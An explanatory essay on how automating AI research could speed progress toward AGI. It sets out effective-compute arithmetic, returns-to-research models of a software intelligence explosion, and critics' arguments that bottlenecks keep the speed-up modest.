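# Would automating AI research quickly shorten the path to AGI?

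## What AI research consists of and what automating it would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Forecasts of when it will arrive rest on many assumptions. One of the most important is how the pace of progress will change as AI systems take over the work of making better AI systems. This is called AI research automation, and it covers writing code, running experiments, choosing what to try and judging the results.

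*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of automating AI research to Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them and run a growing share of the experiments. How much this affects when AGI arrives depends on what research needs besides people to do it.

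### What goes into a better model

The most visible input is training compute, the computing power a company uses to train a model it will deploy. It grows when companies buy more chips and build data centres to hold them. A large training run can occupy those chips for three months or more.

Companies also need experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas. Researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they try it on small models before risking it on a big one. Experiments and training runs share a limited supply of chips, and lately so do the AI agents that write code and analyse results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay.

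Data is easier to overlook. Models learn from internet text, expert demonstrations and, increasingly, material generated by other models. Better data can substitute for a great deal of computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train.

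The remaining input, research labour, is the one that automation changes directly. The effect on the other inputs is slower and less certain. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost as soon as it exists, while better or more plentiful chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose a researcher has the idea that a model would learn mathematics better if the hardest problems came late in its training. The researcher then designs an experiment, deciding which small models to train, what to compare them with, and how large a difference would count as success. Next, someone has to write the code, assemble the problems and run the experiment, which may mean spreading it over many machines and watching for crashes. Someone then has to work out whether any gain is real or came from a bug, a lucky run or a leak of test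 questions. If it looks real, the company must decide whether to scale it up, perhaps by building the change into its next big training run, where a mistake could waste months of computing.

Real projects return to earlier steps more often than this, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a finer breakdown, modelled on the US government's catalogue of occupations. It divides the job into six kinds of work (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and then into more than sixty tasks, and scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A score of 2 means that AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work. A score of 4 means that AI does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

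At the end of 2026, AI is strongest in the middle of the sequence, where it writes code, runs experiments and keeps them running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a short description of the problem and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the single debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two to three days. AI also handles a good part of the analysis, such as charting results and spotting patterns across many runs.

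People still choose which problems to work on, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up, pause it or release it. OpenAI described people's role this way in September 2026, and the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November describes it in nearly the same terms. OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch AI's six kinds of work and found that output of every kind had grown between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

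The line between the middle and the ends is blurry. In some projects AI systems propose their own ideas and test them. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The middle also still needs people. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the OpenAI agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. As AI does more, checking its work takes up more of people's time. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

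### Effective compute

More computing power and better methods both improve AI models, and researchers measure their combined effect as "effective compute". Suppose a new method lets a company train a model of a given ability with a third of the computing power it needed before. The company could spend less, but more often it uses as much computing power as before and gets a better model. The old method would have needed three times the computing power to produce that model, so the company's effective compute has tripled even though its training compute hasn't changed.

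Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly misleading, because better data raises it too. Epoch AI suspects that data may account for most of the recent gains.

Effective compute is a rough unit because it credits a method with the same factor at every scale, and some methods are worth far more at large scales. In tests described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute on small training runs than an older design, the LSTM, to get the same result. On runs thirty times larger, it needed 26 times less. The unit also depends on how researchers measure ability. They mostly use benchmarks, and if models have improved mainly at the things benchmarks test, growth in effective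 compute overstates growth in ability.

Even so, faster software research does not speed up progress proportionally, because effective compute is defined as physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. Better methods and data raise only software efficiency, while physical compute grows as fast as companies can obtain chips and power.

Software research also speeds up less than the researchers do. A ten-week project might consist of four weeks of coding, four of waiting for experiments to finish, and two of deciding what to do and interpreting the results. An AI that did all the coding instantly would cut the project to six weeks, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Researchers can fill the waiting time with other projects, but those projects need chips too.

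The researcher speed-up, the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done in a given time, is larger than the overall speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the pace at which models improve. Estimates of how much larger vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff guessed that AI was multiplying their output about fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a gain roughly ten times bigger, or about fortyfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research estimated that a gain of about fivefold would be enough, though it described this figure as a guess. Anyone using reports of higher researcher output to forecast a date for AGI has to choose between these estimates, which differ by a factor of eight, or find a better one.

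### How much sooner AGI would arrive

As an illustration with invented round figures, suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and AGI requires a million times more effective compute than today's models have had. The efficiency figure is somewhat cautious, since *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- or fourfold, and Epoch AI's best guess is nearer tenfold.

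At the present pace, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. That compounds to about 180-fold after two years, 33,000-fold after four years, and a million-fold after 5.3 years.

Now let software research run three times as fast, with chips arriving as before. Each calendar year holds three years' worth of software progress, so algorithmic efficiency grows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27-fold a year and effective compute 121.5-fold. The wait falls to 2.9 years. If software research runs ten times as fast, algorithmic efficiency grows about 59,000-fold a year and the wait is 1.1 years. For any speed-up *s*, the formula is

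years to AGI = ln(1,000,000) ÷ (ln 4.5 + *s* × ln 3)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A threefold speed-up of software research brings AGI 1.8 times closer and a tenfold speed-up brings it 4.8 times closer. Chips explain the shortfall, since at the present pace they supply more than half of the growth (measured in doublings) and they have not sped up at all.

As software progress speeds up, it accounts for a larger share of total progress. In the tenfold case it accounts for nearly all of it, and halting the growth of the company's training compute would delay AGI by less than two months. This is why people who expect very fast progress pay so much attention to software. But the formula is also least trustworthy in this case, because it assumes that researchers could keep finding improvements at ten times the normal rate without larger training runs or more chips to test them on.

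Nobody knows the true gap, and the example uses a million only to make the arithmetic easy. If the gap were a thousand, every wait in the example would be half as long, and if it were a billion, every wait would be 50% longer. Forecasters who extrapolate effective compute still have to decide how much of it would match the world's best AI researchers, and Epoch AI says they do so on "vibes". Perhaps no amount would be enough. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but allows that adding compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would require a new idea.

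The example also assumes a constant speed-up, but a real one would change. It could grow, because better AI does more research and that research yields better AI, or shrink, because good ideas get harder to find. AISI's primer mentions that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### When research becomes automated, and how much that changes

People often confuse the question of when AI will be able to do AI research with the question of how much faster progress would then become. Someone who expects automation within two years may think it will speed up progress only slightly, while someone who expects it in ten years may think it will speed up progress greatly.

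The table uses the same invented figures to show how the answers combine. It gives the years from today until AGI for speed-ups of different sizes that begin at different times.

| Pace of software research | Speed-up begins today | Begins in two years | Begins in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Three times as fast | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

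If AGI would otherwise be 5.3 years away, a threefold speed-up that starts in two years would bring it sooner than a tenfold speed-up that starts in four. By the fourth year, even an unlimited speed-up could save no more than 1.3 years. A forecast of when AI research will be fully automated is therefore little help in predicting when AGI will arrive without estimates of how far away AGI would otherwise be and how large the speed-up would be.

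OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan, Winter and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and project that it will be able to complete projects of several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. Automation will probably not happen on a single date, because tasks pass from people to machines one at a time, and some of the speed-up comes before the last task is automated.

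There is less evidence about how much automating AI research would change. Experts disagreed about how far automation could go at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which was the basis for CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. AI companies hold much of the evidence that might settle the matter. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, see internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

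There are three main positions. Some researchers think each advance from automated research would speed up the next, compressing years of progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues take this possibility seriously, based on evidence they call preliminary. Others expect a modest gain, because experiments would still need scarce chips, training runs would take months and AI would be poor at some of the work. Still others expect AI to improve quickly in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, while general ability improves much more slowly because the feedback it depends on is slow and unclear.

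## The case that automated research would compress years of progress into months

I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in the mid-1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added the proviso, quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

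The modern version is narrower and concerns whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months through better software alone, on chips that companies already have. This would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case that this could happen in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Chan and colleagues made the case again in September 2026, with better-known co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the newer paper is not independent confirmation of the older one.

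Neither paper predicts an explosion outright. Forethought considers one "at least decently likely" if the stock of chips stayed fixed and people did nothing to prevent it, and Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

### A workforce of millions

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can train one can also run many copies. Chan and colleagues use tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, to estimate how many researchers those copies would amount to. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

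The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimates 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human thought. If a model's token is worth as much as a token of human thinking, and people think at 380 words a minute, OpenAI could run about 80 million workers. An estimate based on the number of tokens a model needs to finish a software task gives between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method divides the chips' computing power by a rough figure for the human brain's and gives only about 100,000. Even that is about ten times the total staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000.

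Epoch AI's count of AI workers covers only tasks that AI can already do. To treat those workers as top researchers, Chan and colleagues have to assume that AI reaches expert level while costing no more to run than today's models, but it might cost much more at first. Forethought acknowledges that early systems could need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The estimates also assume that the AI workers would use all the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers.

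To judge how much extra researchers would speed up progress, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or that their researchers worked a tenth as fast. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is good evidence that research labour matters today, but weaker evidence that a thousand times more labour would matter a great deal, because a company can suffer badly from losing most of its staff and still gain little from hiring more people than it can use.

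### How the loop could speed up or fade

The AI researchers would then improve the software they run on. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would then make the next improvement. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

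A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary set of chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

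Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern holds, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Something outside the model, such as a limit on how efficient software can be, would prevent it.

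In the example, progress speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists use an equation for technological progress that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI research, it is

new efficiency per unit of time = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done in the same time. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever, and the higher β is, the faster those percentage gains shrink.

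Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed human staff, L stays the same and growth slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, companies have to hire enough people for L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of labour then produces λ ÷ β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is r, the returns to research.

Full automation changes what happens to L. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run, so L grows in step with A. Replacing L with a multiple of A gives

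growth rate of A = c′ × A^(λ−β)

where c′ is another constant. If λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is greater than 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down. In Forethought's example, r is about 0.6 when the papers per doubling triple and about 1.7 when they rise by half. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so the values in that paper are not comparable, although the threshold is also 1.)

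The assumption that L grows in step with A is easiest to defend when better software reduces the compute needed to run AI, since the freed compute can run more copies. But the existing estimates of r measure how much compute it takes to train a model, and gains in training efficiency produce better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues treat a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to a doubling of headcount, which they call "potentially questionable". This may even understate the effect, because a huge number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius, in which case an improvement in quality would be worth more than any increase in headcount.

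### Why r does not determine the speed

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over all the research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and the pace of software research is ten times higher after about 4.1 years. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, r is again 1.5, but the pace is ten times higher after only about 2.5 years. The time until the pace is *s* times higher is

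years = (1 − 1/*s*) ÷ ((λ − β) × ln 3)

The table gives the pace as a multiple of the pace at the start, and adds a case in which r is below 1.

| Years after full automation | r = 1.5 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.4) | r = 1.5 (λ = 1, β = 2/3) | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | 12 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 8.3 | (infinite after 2.7 years) | 0.60 |

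The slower of the two accelerating cases also needs a 100,000-fold rise in efficiency before the pace is ten times higher, compared with 1,000-fold in the faster case. If software reaches its limits before then, the pace never gets that high.

With r = 0.8, the pace falls by a quarter in two years and by half in about six. The AI workforce keeps growing, but more slowly than ideas get harder to find.

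A fading feedback loop could still produce a burst of progress if automation suddenly sped up research at the start. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which efficiency first doubles in one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in just under a year. Forethought guesses that the capacity of the best AI systems now grows by roughly that much each year, from software and chips combined.

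### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI to set the equation's parameters at λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, about as long as a doubling takes now. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times faster than today about 17 months after AI research is fully automated. At that pace, a year's worth of present-day progress takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays at about 1.4 and that no other bottleneck appears.

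Progress would be much slower for most of the 17 months than at the end. On these figures, the first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take 18 months, compared with 45 months at a constant pace. The next ten would take little more than a month. If AGI required a thousand times more efficiency than the first fully automated AI researcher had, the loop would bring it forward by a little over two years, and the fastest progress would come after AGI.

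λ also looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of people working at the same time would more than double their output. As Ord presents the equation, λ cannot exceed 1, because it reflects the effort researchers lose to duplication and coordination. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years instead of 17 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

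### Forethought's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes that jump and a ceiling on how good software can get. Its simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but the compute for experiments does not grow.

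In Davidson and Houlden's equation, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of software progress by 5.5, the square root of 30. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because they also duplicate each other's work. Together, these changes provide 900 times the labour and make progress about 15 times faster. Survey estimates from five AI researchers imply a factor of about ten. To be cautious, Davidson and Houlden chose eight as their median.

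| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at the recent pace, before software reaches its ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Rise in pace from having twice as many researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In each run, r falls by a fixed amount each time software efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. With median values, progress therefore accelerates at first, then slows after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

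Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. They measure a year of progress by the recent pace, which includes gains from both software and chips. Because they attribute half of that progress to software, three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements. They note that three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, from ChatGPT. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI research leads to a new paradigm.

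These probabilities depend heavily on the chosen ranges. If r can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with each doubling equally likely, it exceeds 1 in 58% of runs, which almost entirely determines how often progress accelerates. The median of 1.2 began as a measurement of 1.4 for image recognition. Five adjustments, several of them little more than guesses, raised it to 4 and then lowered it to 1.2. The ceiling is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain learns using about a ten-thousandth of the computing they expect the AI's training to take, then guess how far software could surpass the brain.

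Requiring training runs to become shorter as progress speeds up hardly changes the model's results. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32% in a version where AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years, presumably because that version also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. Every version assumes that more labour can keep making up for scarce experiment compute, though with diminishing returns. Critics dispute this assumption, and Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

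### What could get in the way

Both papers acknowledge that r may be lower than past data suggest. Researchers measured it while computing power was growing quickly, and some of the improvements they credited to better methods may have depended on the extra computing power. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range that runs from half the threshold to twice it. The equation itself could also fail. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year, a tiny fraction of what an intelligence explosion would involve.

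Compute for experiments is another possible limit, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed. They are also unsure whether data will be a limit. By their account, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a program can check the answers. AI research is partly similar, since an agent can make a change and test whether it improves the model. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

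Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation overcomes this problem if it spreads fast enough. They add that nobody has data on which tasks would remain or how much they would slow research.

The time needed to train models could also slow progress, but Forethought argues that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still put ten times more effective compute into the model. Nobody knows how often companies could repeat this.

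Ord shows that the length of each round of the feedback loop matters more than the standard equation implies. The equation treats every improvement as feeding back at once, but real improvements arrive in rounds. If a round can never be shorter than, say, a week, only 52 fit into a year, and however large each gain is, efficiency cannot become infinite as it does in the simple models. Infinite growth would require the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many into a finite time. A minimum round length does not rule out years of progress in a few months, because growth in rounds of fixed length can still be faster than exponential.

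Chan and his co-authors think that, as of September 2026, the productivity gains from automating AI research were not yet large enough to trigger the explosion, although the newest systems were probably getting close.

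## The case that progress would speed up only modestly

Critics of the intelligence-explosion argument mostly accept that AI already speeds up AI research. But they doubt that each gain will make the next come faster, because they expect the parts of the work that AI does not speed up to limit the overall pace.

### What the critics predict

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert named this view in March 2026, in the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*. The improvement is "lossy" because friction uses up part of each gain before it can feed into the next. Lambert predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and that AI would become central to how companies develop models, but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight and this period of lossy improvement to last a few years. Lambert allows that AI could still become able to replace most remote workers, which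 many people would call AGI. In a reply beneath the essay, someone who appears to be Lambert says today's AI is already AGI. Lambert therefore disagrees with the views in the previous section more about how fast progress will be than about when AGI will arrive.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate appears to rest on a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two researchers at METR (2026) and seven other economists. Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but sees no evidence for a sudden explosion to superintelligence "anytime soon". He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and writes, "I could well be next".

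In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly while society changes at the slower pace of people and organisations. Their forecast is about relative speeds, not dates, and mostly concerns what happens after AI improves, so it is compatible with AGI arriving soon. They have doubts about automated research because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In a separate note, Narayanan makes the bolder prediction that automating even 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break in the pace of progress.

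### Why the remaining work sets the limit

The critics rely on Amdahl's law, which the first section introduced. If AI does 80 days of a 100-day project instantly, the project goes five times as fast, and no further improvement in how AI handles those 80 days can make it go any faster. More generally, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest untouched, then

overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

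| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI does it ten times as fast | Overall speed if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

This is why the critics give little weight to how quickly AI writes code. The speedup depends on the share of a project's time that is automated, and a company where AI writes 80% of the code may have automated much less than 80% of the time. AI can also add to the remaining work. If people in the example needed ten extra days to check the AI's work, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast.

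The main reply is that the share of research that AI doesn't speed up shrinks as models improve. A reader of Lambert's essay asked whether the friction was fixed "or just today's bottleneck". By the same formula, cutting that share from 20% to 10% doubles the maximum speed, and cutting it to 5% doubles the speed again. If each generation of models halved the remaining share, the maximum speed would double with each generation.

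Some evidence suggests that the share is shrinking. OpenAI's research "intern" works under human direction, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company is making strong progress towards its automated researcher, which would set its own research questions and need less supervision. The formula also assumes that the mix of work never changes, but companies can rearrange the work, for example by using plentiful AI labour to plan fewer and more informative experiments.

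To predict a lasting limit, the critics need to identify an obstacle that better AI cannot remove. The obvious candidate is a shortage of compute for experiments. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the time experiments take and the intuition of the best few researchers, but does not show that AI could never acquire that intuition. Lambert says only one source of friction will never disappear, the politics of deciding who gets money and chips. Companies are unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of compute without human approval. But Lambert does not consider this friction substantial.

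In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, which OpenAI released about six years apart. With the invented growth rates from the first section, and chips arriving no faster than now, software research would have to go about 13 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the work that still required people or experiments could then be no more than about 8% of the original total.

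Even without an intelligence explosion, a modest speedup in research can bring AGI much sooner than the present pace implies. In the first section's example, AGI is 5.3 years away at the present pace, but it would arrive within two years if software research went five times as fast from today.

### Work that people can't write down as a task

Narayanan argues that the unautomated share of the work will not shrink to nothing. People can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they keep the work between these tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. A company could therefore automate every task on its list and still have to wait for people to do work the list left out.

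This argument is hard to test because, once AI takes over a piece of work, one can always say that the work could be specified after all. Measuring how much of a project's time still depends on people would be more informative. Narayanan also has a reason to want the bottleneck to remain, since it gives people opportunities to oversee AI. But a company that keeps people involved for safety could later remove them, perhaps under pressure from competitors.

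Kapoor and colleagues tested how AI agents handle research questions that nobody has broken into tasks. They gave the agents questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents worked without seeing the papers, and human experts then reviewed the results. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the agents could do the engineering but kept going when their approach was clearly failing. Kapoor and colleagues report that the reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

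That result applies to the agents available in mid-2026, and Narayanan accepts that AI could overcome such limits in the near future. Patel argues that AI research offers plenty of measurable goals to train on, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If Patel is right, AI could become good at this research before anyone writes down everything a good researcher does.

### Growing complexity

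Lambert also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined. This is weak evidence because patents differ enormously in value. Lambert's experience with post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into a useful assistant, is more relevant. By Lambert's estimate, more than 90% of the difficulty there comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

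A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, shows how strong such a brake could be. It supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, where ever larger increases in computing power buy the same gain in skill. The rate at which intelligence grows would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

rate of growth of I = *k* × log(I)

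Here I is intelligence and *k* is a constant. On this assumption, a rise in intelligence from 10 to 100 would double the rate of growth, but doubling it again would take a rise from 100 to 10,000. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly in proportion to T × log(T), which is only slightly faster than linear growth, so the machines would improve themselves continuously without an intelligence explosion.

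The post calls it plausible that machine design works like this but says nobody can know for sure. Algorithmic efficiency has so far multiplied each year, much faster than the chess model implies, though companies also spent more each year to achieve this.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) offers more direct evidence of diminishing returns. According to figures from OpenAI, its use of AI tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens therefore came with about 7% more experiments. But experiments need chips as well as labour, so their number could not have kept up with the tokens. The figures also don't measure whether researchers chose better experiments or learned more from each one.

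Naam also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* the pace of progress. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of useful work and still leave the pace unchanged.

Chan and colleagues already allow for this problem through the exponent β in their equation. Lambert and Allen give reasons to think that β is above zero, which nobody in the debate denies, but they don't show that it is large enough to stop the acceleration. Naam does address that question, estimating the loop's strength at between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is enough for the loop to sustain itself. Forethought's range for r, between 0.5 and 2, is much higher, although the two figures come from different models.

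### Directing thousands of agents

A company that can run millions of AI workers has to find useful work for them all. Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to directing three or four AI agents. Some people would also benefit from 30 or 40 agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Fortune reported that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. This average measures effort rather than the number of agents, but it is far from hundreds of AI workers per person.

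Lambert expects AI to run into the same problem if it takes over assigning tasks. Copies of one model tend to generate the same solutions, so adding copies leads to more and more repetition. Salvaggio makes a similar point, comparing a closed loop of such agents to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its speaker. The experiments Naam reviews suggest that adding agents helps solve many problems sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable.

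Later events have challenged one of these claims, Lambert's statement in March that it would be "nearly impossible" to channel 10,000 AI workers at one problem. By mid-October, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and press reports credited a swarm of 10,000 agents. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Patel as saying it took 88 hours.

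This counts against Lambert's claim as a general rule. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because mathematicians and computers can check a proof without training another model, while agents trying thousands of ideas for better AI would need chips to test them. It is also unclear how much of the result came from the size of the swarm and how much from the ability of the model behind it.

Even if every researcher became more productive, science as a whole might not speed up as much. Narayanan describes a "production-progress paradox" in which individual researchers have been getting more done while collective progress has slowed by most measures. If everyone consults similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, although Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

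### Earlier technologies that helped to build their successors

People have long used their newest technology to make the next generation of it. *When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) cites Naam's argument that machines designing machines would therefore be less of a break with the past than it sounds.

Computer chips are the clearest case. Engineers design them with software that runs on earlier chips, since nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand. Faster chips run better design software, which helps engineers make faster chips. This loop has operated for decades without causing explosive progress. For much of that time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is very fast but steady, and chipmakers needed more engineers and more expensive factories to maintain that pace.

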